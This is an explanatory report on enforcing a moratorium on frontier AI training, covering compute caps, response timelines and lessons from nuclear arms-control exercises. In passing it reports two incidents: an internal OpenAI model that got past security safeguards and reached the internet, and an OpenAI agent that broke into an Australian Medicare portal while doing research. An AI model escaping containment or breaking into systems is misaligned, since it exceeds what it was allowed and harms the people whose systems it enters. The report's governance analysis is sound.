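# Testing enforcement readiness through exercises before frontier AI training resumes

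## Background: training moratoria and the question of what follows detection

A training moratorium is a binding halt by governments on the training of AI systems above a stated limit. Researchers have drafted treaties that would impose one, arguing that the most capable systems may become dangerous before anyone learns to control them. A *resumption condition* is something that must be true before governments lift or loosen the moratorium. The obvious conditions concern the technology, such as whether developers can build these systems safely. Governments would also need to show that they can stop a developer or a state that breaks the rules. This ability is called enforcement readiness, and exercises, from tabletop discussions to practical drills, are one way to test it.

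### Training runs and the counting of computing

A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. In a training run, software feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The longest and most expensive stage is pre-training. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that the model develops its basic capabilities during this stage.

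A training run consists of arithmetic, so its size is naturally measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as one multiplication. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that capacity in use, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, Nvidia's H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. At 40% of that capacity, a thousand chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and ten thousand would need about three days.

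A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP used to train one system. The case for caps is mostly practical. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore think, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that governments could locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Data centres and their power supplies are also hard to hide. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that an agreement could compel data centre operators to produce logs. Chips might one day attest cryptographically to what they computed without exposing the details. Algorithms and data, the other ingredients of a model, are easy to copy and leave far less to inspect.

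The amount of computing used in training is only a proxy for danger, though. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. Algorithms also improve, so a fixed cap on training operations allows more capable models each year.

### What two drafts would forbid

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states would prohibit all AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, both civilian and military. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could proceed if they showed that they were following safeguards such as information security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. The draft also bans human-level AI regardless of how much computing it uses, and provides for a review of the upper threshold at least once a year because the parties expect dangerous systems to need less computing over time.

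The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission. The coalition would also restrict some research into algorithms, because a discovery that greatly reduced the compute needed for training would undermine the cap.

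Both drafts set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, but they prohibit different things. Miotti's prohibition extends to deployment, possession and use, so on its face a company that merely kept running a large model from before the treaty would be in breach. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves current AI systems in service. The difference matters because models that anyone can download already exceed the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

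Miotti's draft would let a new international agency lift the halt on compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level and superhuman systems safely. A separate article obliges states to test emergency plans for stopping a training run. Governments could also lift a halt in stages, for example by raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and keeping everything above that illegal. Inspectors would then have a harder job than under the original halt, because lawful and unlawful large runs use the same kinds of buildings and chips.

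### Company pauses in 2026

No binding moratorium was known to be in force anywhere in early December 2026, but companies had made a series of voluntary pauses that year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains so that work on the risks could keep up, and his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* drew support from other major developers. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, described policymakers in mid-September as struggling to find consensus.

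At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though smaller-scale research continued and the company may extend the delay. The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Under its proposal, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar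 la IA de frontera*, Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps and wants a law that would let regulators block a training run, but he gives no values for the thresholds. Capability thresholds are closer than compute caps to what governments worry about, but a model must be at least partly trained before anyone can measure its capabilities, and an outside inspector would depend on the developer for access to it.

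In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to develop powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues hold that the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until the catastrophic risks are under control, but they admit that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist.

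The company pauses offer little evidence about enforcement. Pausing had drawbacks (OpenAI spoke of a "real competitive cost"), but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume without breaking any law, and no government has to respond.

### Violations and the response chain

Under a moratorium, a violation is any act forbidden by the agreement or the national law behind it. Training above the cap is the main example. Less conspicuous violations include starting a mid-sized run without the approval required by MIRI's draft, or failing to declare a large store of chips, as required by Miotti's. Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would only have to declare large runs and submit them to monitoring. Even then, he has the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one.

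The central case also needs careful drafting. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a lawyer for an accused company could argue that the definition, read literally, excludes most of the run.

The response chain has six steps. It begins with detection, when, for example, power readings and chip records point to an illegal run in a data centre. Investigators then attribute the run, which may belong to the owner of the building, a customer renting the chips from abroad, or a government behind either. An authorised body formally finds that the activity breaches the agreement. Governments decide how to respond, and officials carry out the decision, for example by ordering a shutdown or imposing sanctions. Finally, inspectors confirm that the computing has stopped and has not moved elsewhere.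 A failure or delay at any step can leave the violator with what it wanted. If ten thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, a response that takes a month will end after the model is finished, and copies of it may be anywhere by then.

### Iklé's question

The classic statement of the problem comes from nuclear arms control. Around 1960, the debate over a nuclear test ban focused on detection, and it still did in early 1963. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union was then offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Fred Charles Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already argued that detection was only part of the difficulty, first in *The Violation of Arms-Control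 Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, and then in *After Detection—What?* (1961), published in *Foreign Affairs*.

Fred Iklé argued that the political and military consequences of a violation, once others have detected it, decide whether the violator gains from it. A high probability of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", a phrase quoted in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001). A state entering an agreement should therefore study how an opponent might escape the penalty as closely as how that opponent might escape notice.

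A little algebra (a simplification, and not Iklé's own) shows how much hangs on this. Let *p* be the probability that others detect a violation and *r* the probability that they respond effectively once they have. Let *G* be the violator's gain if nobody stops it and *L* its loss if somebody does. On average, cheating pays whenever

(1 − *pr*) × *G* > *pr* × *L*.

With *p* and *r* both at 0.9, a penalty worth about a quarter of the gain is enough to deter. If *r* falls to 0.2 while the chance of detection, *p*, stays at 0.9, the penalty must exceed four and a half times the gain. Even perfect detection would only reduce that to four times the gain. The numbers are invented, and real governments do not calculate so neatly, but the example shows why better monitoring can do little for a treaty whose members are unlikely to act.

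Iklé expected little of world opinion, because people soon forget violations. He thought economic and political sanctions would deter cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he doubted that they would work without military measures behind them. Some of those measures would only restore the injured state to the position it would have held without the agreement. A violator facing nothing worse risks very little, and Iklé summed up its bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the algebra, this is the case where *L* is zero, and cheating is worthwhile unless detection and response are both certain. Iklé had more confidence in punitive measures that go beyond restoration, above all a lasting rise in military spending by states that no longer believed the violator's intentions were peaceful.

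The restorative option looks even worse for a compute cap, where it would mean the other parties resuming training themselves. They would start behind the violator and restart the race that the moratorium was supposed to stop.

Iklé also argued that punishing a violation is politically difficult because it burdens the injured state as well as the violator. Deterrence requires what he called a double sacrifice, in which the injured state accepts both a heavier defence burden and the risk of sharper military competition. It may be unwilling to do so, because by the time the evidence is in, the violation has already happened and the government may have long-term policies "which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". The government also needs public support, which requires evidence that looks authoritative and impartial. International organisations can help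 sustain the will to punish, but the violator can also exploit their weaknesses.

Forty years later, Roberts found much that Iklé had not foreseen, including specialised treaty bodies and a larger role for the UN Security Council. He also found new reasons for inaction. When a treaty has many members, a violation threatens only some of them. Middle Eastern states, for example, took little interest in North Korea's nuclear breaches, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Allies may have honest reasons to doubt American evidence, but some must also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to agree to penalties.

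Whether members of an AI moratorium would act on a detected violation depends on what they believe. If they accept that one illegal training run could endanger everybody, each has a stake in stopping it. A government that joined under pressure, or that privately doubts the danger, still has reasons to ignore the violation.

The historical record mostly supports Iklé. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) examined four long-running violations: German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Iraq's weapons programmes and North Korea's. Deterrence failed in all four, and only the Krasnoyarsk case ended in peaceful compliance. That case also illustrates the argument most clearly, because the Soviet leadership built the radar despite the likelihood of detection, assuming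 that the American response would be tolerable. In the other cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Britain and France had tired of enforcing Versailles by 1927, and several members of the Security Council wanted to resume profitable relations with Iraq. As the researchers acknowledge, the sample is skewed because it includes only cases where a state cheated, so it cannot show how often fear of a response deterred other states from cheating.

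Koch and colleagues recommend that the United States identify likely violations in advance and, as far as possible, decide how it would respond to each. They add that a government may be reluctant to reveal that it is preparing for a treaty partner to cheat, even though doing so would help deter cheating. An exercise that other states can observe is one way to reveal these preparations.

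## What enforcement readiness is and how it can be measured

To grade an exercise, someone must first decide what a ready government would be able to do. Research on AI agreements offers little help because most of it is about finding violations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an agreement into rules, institutions that penalise violations, and technical mechanisms, but analyse only the mechanisms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists enforcement, attribution and ambiguous findings as challenges beyond the mechanisms of verification, and suggests they may be manageable.

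Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come closer with their Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They want governments to build it before anyone needs it. So far the proposal is mostly a list of questions, such as whether a US president who wanted to stop AI development tomorrow could do so, under which legal powers, and through what chain of command. They suggest war games as one way to clarify the design.

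### Authority, capacity, speed and willingness

Enforcement readiness is the demonstrated ability to complete the response chain in time, with the powers, people and plans already in place. It has four parts. Authority is a legal power to act that somebody already holds when the alarm is raised. Capacity is the people and resources needed to use that authority, such as investigators who can interpret a data centre's power readings, lawyers with a draft order on file, and a current contact for every large facility. Speed is how long the whole chain takes compared with how long the violator needs. Willingness is whether the people who hold the authority will use it against the actual violator, which may be an ally, a major trading partner or a favoured domestic company.

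A state with perfect monitoring but no legal power to act is ready only for violators who stop when asked. It would learn of an illegal training run within a minute, but its officials could only telephone the company, publish what they know, or ask the legislature for a new law, which would take days at least.

Another state might have a law that lets a minister close any data centre within an hour, but no official who has ever practised using it. Nobody knows whether to serve the order on the building's owner or the customer renting the chips, and the night-shift engineer cannot tell a real order from a hoax. The shutdown may still happen, but several days late. Exercises would help this state a great deal, but would do little for the state without legal powers beyond drawing attention to that gap.

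The four parts of readiness require different measurements. A lawyer can check authority in a desk review by identifying the provision, the official who may invoke it and the deputy who acts when that official is unavailable. Measuring capacity takes both an inventory and drills, and speed has to be timed. Willingness is the hardest to measure, and an exercise probably cannot do it, because participants do not face the consequences of a bold decision.

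Economic theory can at least show when a response would be in a government's interest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, in which either may secretly resume development and the other may respond by restarting its own. Restarting makes sense for the injured country only if the strategic position it recovers, discounted by the chance of a catastrophe, is worth more than the added cost and danger of a two-sided race. In the paper's illustration, the benefit is 1.2 and the cost 0.8, in arbitrary units, so the threat to restart is credible. This assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in such a race. Above about 53%, with the other inputs unchanged, restarting is no longer worthwhile. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has less reason to respond by racing, and its willingness to enforce the pause will depend on having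 another response prepared. Ordering a company on its own territory to shut down does not carry the same cost and danger.

### Detection, deterrence and safe AI

Detection is the first step of the response chain, and a government can be excellent at it without being ready for the later steps. Deterrence usually goes together with readiness, but it depends on what a potential violator believes. A government that isn't ready can therefore deter violations by bluffing convincingly, and a well-drilled response has no deterrent effect if nobody has heard of it.

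In Gan's example, deterring a breakout takes much less monitoring than reliably stopping one. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter the follower, because the expected loss from being caught then cancels the expected gain from cheating. If the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. That is more than three times what either country would pay for, because the gain from cooperating limits how much each will spend on checking. These payoffs are invented, as Gan makes clear, but the distinction does not depend on them, since a treaty can make cheating unprofitable on average without being able to stop a government that cheats anyway.

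Readiness is also separate from the safety of the AI systems themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their proposed halt, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and an established consensus that its methods work. All these conditions could be met while a government still had no means of stopping a developer who ignored the approved methods. A government could also license a dangerous training run even if it were able to shut down any data centre in an hour.

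### The time condition

The response has to end before the illicit run does. Counting from the moment the run starts, this means

*t*(detect) + *t*(attribute) + *t*(find) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*(run).

The time needed for a formal finding counts toward the total whenever officials may not act without one. Confirmation can come after the deadline, but nobody knows whether the action worked until confirmation arrives. Barnett and Scher give a similar condition for a world where states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They say that seeing a rival's project and disrupting it must both be consistently faster than the rival's route to a decisive advantage.

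*T*(run) is the compute cap divided by the number of useful operations all the chips together perform each second. Each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 per second at 40% of its capacity. The table gives the time a run takes to reach the approval threshold (10^22 FLOP) and the ban threshold (10^24 FLOP) in Scher and colleagues' draft.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
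| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

If a training run uses a thousand chips, a government has about four weeks to respond, enough for investigators to visit the site and for ministers to meet twice. With ten thousand chips, a run that starts on a Friday evening is over by Monday afternoon. With a hundred thousand, the whole response has to be completed in a night, and a procedure that requires an international meeting is unlikely to be that fast. Someone must therefore already have the authority to suspend the run before the decision is debated.

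The legal trigger matters as much as how quickly officials act. An unapproved run breaches the draft at 10^22 FLOP, when it is 1% complete, so officials who can act on the missing approval have nearly all of the run left. If they must first prove that the run has passed 10^24 FLOP, they have already missed the deadline.

Limits on chips can also give enforcers more time. Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and a cluster of that size would need about five years. But large monitored data centres would remain, because their draft keeps existing AI systems in service. They acknowledge the worry that this leaves the breakout time too short. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might extend it to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the chips and rely on strong verification and political will. Their draft therefore requires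 a faster response than a stricter one would.

Even a response that meets the condition may not fully succeed. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so if inspectors stop a run at 95%, the latest copy may be a nearly finished model. The order therefore has to cover the saved copies as well as the chips. If the response comes too late, governments must control the use of a finished model, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures than preventing its training.

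The deadline can also change during a moratorium. Gan's version of the time condition requires the detection delay plus the delay in carrying out the response to be shorter than the time a cheating follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level of capability. If the pause is due to end before the response would be complete, the time left in the pause is the deadline instead. The follower's catch-up time is measured in months because it covers a whole development programme, not one training run. In the example, it falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though neither side has cheated or advanced. It falls because the stock of computing grows, which Gan assumes doubles every six months, so a programme that begins later moves faster.

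A standard that was adequate at the start can therefore become inadequate without anyone noticing. A breakout beginning in month 12 could overtake the leader after 8.6 months. If the parties had agreed that detection within a year was good enough, monitors who found this breakout after ten months would still have met the standard. Slow responses also shorten the time the agreement can last. With no delay in responding, cooperation in Gan's example remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. A one-month delay brings that forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. The dates are illustrative, but a readiness standard needs an expiry date or deadlines that tighten over time.

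### The reliability of the whole chain

An enforcement chain can be fast enough in theory and still fail in practice. Suppose that detection, attribution, the formal finding, the decision and the action each have a 90% chance of succeeding in the time allotted to them. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or 59%. Adding confirmation as an equally reliable sixth step lowers this to 53%. For the five-step chain to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98% of the time.

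This also affects deterrence. In the algebra used to illustrate Iklé's argument, *r* was the probability of an effective response once others have detected a violation. If each of the four steps after detection has a 90% chance of success, *r* is 0.66. With a 90% chance of detection, the penalty then has to exceed about 70% of the violator's gain to deter a violation, compared with about a quarter when *r* was 0.9.

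In practice, the failures will probably be correlated, because a cyberattack on the government's network, a public holiday or a diplomatic crisis could disrupt several steps at once. If each step still works 90% of the time, this correlation raises the chance that the whole chain works. The chain succeeds 90% of the time if all the steps fail on the same occasions, but only 50% of the time if no two steps ever fail together.

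Correlated failures make backups less reliable. Two independent alarm systems that each work 90% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time, but two that depend on the same data feed may both fail 10% of the time. Correlation can also make test results look better than they should. If the common cause of failure is a political crisis, or a violator too powerful to offend, it will be absent from drills held in a quiet week, and every step may appear close to perfect. Testers can't learn how failures combine by testing the steps one at a time.

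### Two measured delays

Real cases suggest how far governments have been from responding in days or hours, although neither of these concerned a limit on training.

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Milestones* records that an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear facility at Natanz and a heavy water facility at Arak in August 2002. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement 37 months later, on 24 September 2005. UN sanctions followed 15 months after that, in December 2006. In those 52 months, a violator with a thousand H100s could complete more than fifty training runs of 10^24 FLOP, one after another.

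Not all of that time was due to slowness. The Board had the authority to make its finding, and an issue brief by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) places the resolution just after talks between Iran and three European governments collapsed. Iran had ended a voluntary suspension of uranium-related work that August. While the talks lasted, governments had a reason to hold back, and they probably believed it was safe to wait. The interval therefore reflects how willing governments were to act at least as much as how fast they could act. (The 2015 nuclear deal later included a snapback rule intended to restore UN sanctions faster.) Governments facing a training run would be just as inclined to negotiate but would have far less time to do so.

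The second delay involves an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Government systems failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an investigation into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

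Documents tabled in parliament make it possible to time the steps that followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lays them out:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, at least 29 days later, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public.
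- Almost 36 hours passed before the agency's cybersecurity staff saw the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- After a weekend, they began validating the report on 14 September, and confirmed the vulnerability the next day.
- The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

On 15 September the agency also reported the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. The wait for someone to open the email was by itself half as long as a 10^24 FLOP run on ten thousand chips, and five times as long as the same run on a hundred thousand.

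The comparison is limited because this was a disclosure about a security hole, not an enforcement action. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the staff who monitored the inbox had no reason to expect anything urgent in it. A moratorium would presumably come with a dedicated channel staffed around the clock. That would shorten the nine days after the email more easily than the 83 days before it, when the government depended on a company to notice what its own system had done and report it.

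### The technical means of halting

Practice can shorten the time officials spend on decisions and paperwork, but other delays depend on equipment and records that governments would have to acquire first. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 technical measures and grades the readiness of each. It grades fifteen as "high", meaning that no technological hurdle remains, twelve as "medium", meaning that real-world use would take significant effort, and eight as "low", meaning that no working prototype exists.

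Officials cannot inspect or switch off chips whose location they do not know, so they first need a register of AI chips. Barnett and colleagues give a high grade to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, and to periodic inspections of data centres. They give a medium grade to concentrating the chips in a small number of declared data centres, and a low grade to chips that can prove their own location. Officials must then be able to recognise a violation. Here Barnett and colleagues give a high grade to setting a compute threshold and to continuous monitoring of data centres, a medium grade to deciding which data centres need monitoring, and a low grade to monitoring through software or features built into the chips.

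The shutdown itself is technically among the easier parts. Data-centre controls, such as kill switches and limits on the connections between chips, receive a high grade. Koopmanschap and Barten also regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort where every chip is in a controlled facility, because the operator can cut the power from a single point. Inspectors can then keep verifying that the hardware stays off. But their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, including an operator's refusal to cut the power.

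Securing model weights against theft or leakage, which matters if a partly trained model must stay on site, is rated only medium. Barnett and colleagues also consider emergencies in which a dangerous AI system is already running. Shutting it down is relatively straightforward while it remains in data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could do so once it has spread to personal computers.

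A high grade does not show whether a government has put the measure in place. Inspections need no new technology, but a state that has hired no inspectors cannot carry them out. The grades are also provisional. The page introducing *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes the paper's ideas as "relatively nascent".

A government that had all of this would still find it difficult to prove its readiness to other states. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whether states could verify each other's compliance with different kinds of AI agreement. It judges that an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies would not be verifiable today, and gives a "maybe" for after five years of serious effort. Rules on what data centres may compute are not verifiable today either, but they get a "yes" after the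 same five years. An emergency agreement is broader than enforcement of a compute cap, so the ratings apply only roughly here. They do suggest that states may be able to check each other's chips before they can check each other's ability to respond.

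## Kinds of exercise and how nuclear bodies use them

States that cannot verify each other's readiness from records and inventories could still watch each other practise. How much they learned would depend on the exercise, which could be anything from an afternoon's discussion among officials to a five-week search of a thousand square kilometres of rough country. Nuclear organisations have run both kinds, and their exercises are probably the closest model for a moratorium.

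### Five kinds of exercise

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) is a common doctrine for planning and evaluating exercises. The programme recognises seven types, some based on discussion and some on practical operations, according to the California Hospital Association's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*. The table includes the four that matter most here. Its fifth row, the no-notice test, is a way of running a practical exercise, not a separate type.

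| Exercise | What participants do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an invented scenario | Gaps in plans, and disputes over who may act | Whether anyone could do what they described |
| War game | Make moves against an opposing team | Ways for a violator to defeat a plan | How likely a real violator is to use them |
| Drill | Carry out one task | The time and error rate for that task | Whether the steps work together |
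| Full-scale exercise | Carry out the whole response with real staff and equipment | Failures in logistics and in handovers between organisations | Performance without warning, and political will |
| No-notice test | Respond without knowing when, or whether, a test will come | What the people on duty can do on an ordinary day | Large responses, which are hard to stage in secret |

A tabletop takes four to eight hours, according to Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types*, and needs little more than a room and a good scenario. It is useful for finding contradictions in rules. In October 1998, for instance, American and Russian specialists held a joint tabletop in Snezhinsk, Russia, on nuclear test inspections, partly to find treaty provisions that needed clarifying. But a tabletop can't test an official's prediction that "we would serve the order that evening."

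In a war game, one team plays the violator and tries to defeat the enforcers' plan. If the enforcers announce their formal finding on Monday and cut the power on Tuesday, the violator's team can spend the night copying the model's weights to another country. The enforcers learn that this move is possible, but they can't estimate how likely it is from a single game, because other players might have done something else.

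A drill usually tests one operation within one organisation. NACCHO, the US association of local health departments, gives the example of a fire department practising decontamination. Staff can repeat a drill often enough to measure how reliably the operation works. If officials reach a data centre's night engineer within ten minutes in 19 calls out of 20, they have evidence that they can make contact quickly, but they still don't know whether a minister would have authorised the call.

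A functional exercise falls between a drill and a full-scale exercise: command staff act for real while organisers simulate everything in the field. This may be the most practical format for a moratorium, because officials could go through every step up to the shutdown without destroying the work of a data centre's customers. In a full-scale exercise, staff take their equipment to the scene and act as if the incident were real. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* warns that this type needs more support than any other, involves many activities at once and has its own safety problems.

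Advance notice changes what any of the practical exercises measures. An organisation that knows the date can put its best people on shift, charge the batteries and update the contact list the week before. An unannounced exercise tests whoever is on duty, but it also carries risks. Staff may mistake a simulated order for a real one and switch off something important, or, after enough tests, mistake a real order for another test. Someone inside the organisation therefore has to be able to stop the exercise. The task also usually has to be small, both to limit these risks and because it would be difficult to assemble ministers from several countries without telling them why.

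### From objectives to repairs

The FEMA programme treats an exercise as one part of a cycle. Organisers begin with objectives that an observer can check. For a moratorium, one objective might be that an emergency suspension order reaches a data centre's operator within two hours of a minister's signature. The organisers then write a scenario in which participants have to attempt this, and prepare messages, called injects, for controllers to send during the exercise. Evaluators, who do not act in the scenario, record what happens against each objective.

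Suppose the order took five hours because the contact list named an engineer who had left the company. The after-action report would record the delay and its cause. An improvement plan would make a named official responsible for correcting the list by a certain date, and a later exercise would test whether the correction had worked. Without those last two steps, the exercise would have revealed the fault but left it unfixed.

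Some nuclear exercises exist mainly to find faults, while others produce a grade with consequences. For an organisation trying to improve, an exercise that finds six faults may be more valuable than one that finds none. But a government hoping to show it is ready for training to resume prefers to find none, and may be tempted to choose an easier scenario.

### Responding to an accident

The IAEA's ConvEx series tests international arrangements for nuclear emergencies under two conventions, one on early notification of an accident and one on assistance. Level 1 exercises check that alerts reach each country's official contact point and that somebody answers. Level 2 exercises practise one part of the response, and level 3 exercises test the whole system.

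One type of level 2 exercise, ConvEx-2c, practises requests for help. In an exercise at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant, teams from the IAEA and eight countries answered simulated requests from the "accident state" and surveyed radiation from the air and from cars. Countries register the help they could offer in a standing database, which saves time in an emergency. But they decide case by case whether to provide that help, so the database is a better record of their capacity than of their willingness.

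Level 3 exercises take place every three to five years. Romania hosted the first in 2005, and the IAEA lists Mexico, Morocco, Hungary and the United Arab Emirates as later hosts. Romania hosted again in 2025, starting on 24 June, with a 36-hour simulation of a severe accident at Cernavodă that included a release of radioactive material. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part, according to the IAEA (2025).

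World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Romania hosting nuclear emergency exercise* (2025) reports that participants had to make decisions and exchange emergency messages in real time. Much of the work was handling information. Specialists at Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, followed and analysed the simulated accident and prepared information for other participants. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) had to survey what governments outside the accident country decided and recommended. A moratorium would need somebody to survey governments' decisions in the same way during a violation, since the violator could exploit differences in which sanctions states impose and when.

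Little has been published about the results. On the day the exercise ended, the IAEA announced a successful conclusion in *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). That can only mean that the exercise was completed, because nobody could have evaluated it by then. The NEA said the international organisations were still analysing the results and identifying gaps.

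ConvEx is good evidence that dozens of governments can rehearse together on a common timetable, but its scenario is an accident from which nobody gains. The host country wants help and its neighbours want information, whereas a state conducting an illegal training run would hide the facts and dispute whatever came out.

### Defending a guarded site

Nuclear security exercises involve an adversary, because they deal with theft, sabotage and smuggling. The IAEA publishes voluntary guidance for states on preparing, conducting and evaluating them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more demanding method at commercial nuclear plants, the force-on-force exercise. A mock adversary team attacks the plant and guards defend it, both using simulated weapons, while other guards with live weapons protect the site. Inspectors judge whether the attackers would have disabled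 the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. A 2005 law requires these evaluations at least once every three years.

The NRC grades each exercise as effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate. An exercise is indeterminate if it went wrong in a way that prevents a fair verdict. In 2025, NRC inspectors conducted 33 exercises during 18 inspections, one of them at a plant that handles weapons-usable nuclear material. The defence was effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Organisers cancelled three more. The 2023 results were similar, with 33 of 35 exercises graded effective, one indeterminate and one ineffective.

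Each inspection therefore includes about two exercises. Guards who would lose one attack in ten would still win both exercises 81% of the time (if the two results are independent), so the totals are better evidence about the industry than a clean result is about one plant. Outsiders can learn little more, because the NRC withholds the detailed results. Force-on-force inspections are also a small part of its security work. Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) counts only 18 among the 184 security inspections in 2023.

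A failed exercise counts as a performance deficiency, and the NRC rates how serious the deficiency is under a written procedure. Plants also run their own exercises, which the NRC treats as a separate programme. Plants get advance notice of the official tests. Inspectors spend separate weeks on site, and from 2027 the schedule will leave three weeks between those visits, so the guards have time to prepare.

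Political support for the tests can also weaken. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, accuses the regulator of cutting its security oversight back to its level before the September 2001 attacks. The group adds that the exercise programme had been in disarray for more than three years when the attacks came.

Force-on-force exercises resemble enforcing a compute cap more closely than ConvEx does, because the opponent is trying to win and failures are recorded. But they test only the "act" step of the response chain. A guard who sees an intruder at the fence already has the authority to respond and does not have to wait for a council to agree that the intruder is there.

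### Searching for a hidden test in Jordan

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions and provides for inspections of places where a member suspects one. The treaty is not in force because nine more states must ratify it (CTBTO, 2025), so nobody can request an inspection yet. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, has rehearsed inspections anyway. It held its first Integrated Field Exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and a larger one in Jordan in late 2014.

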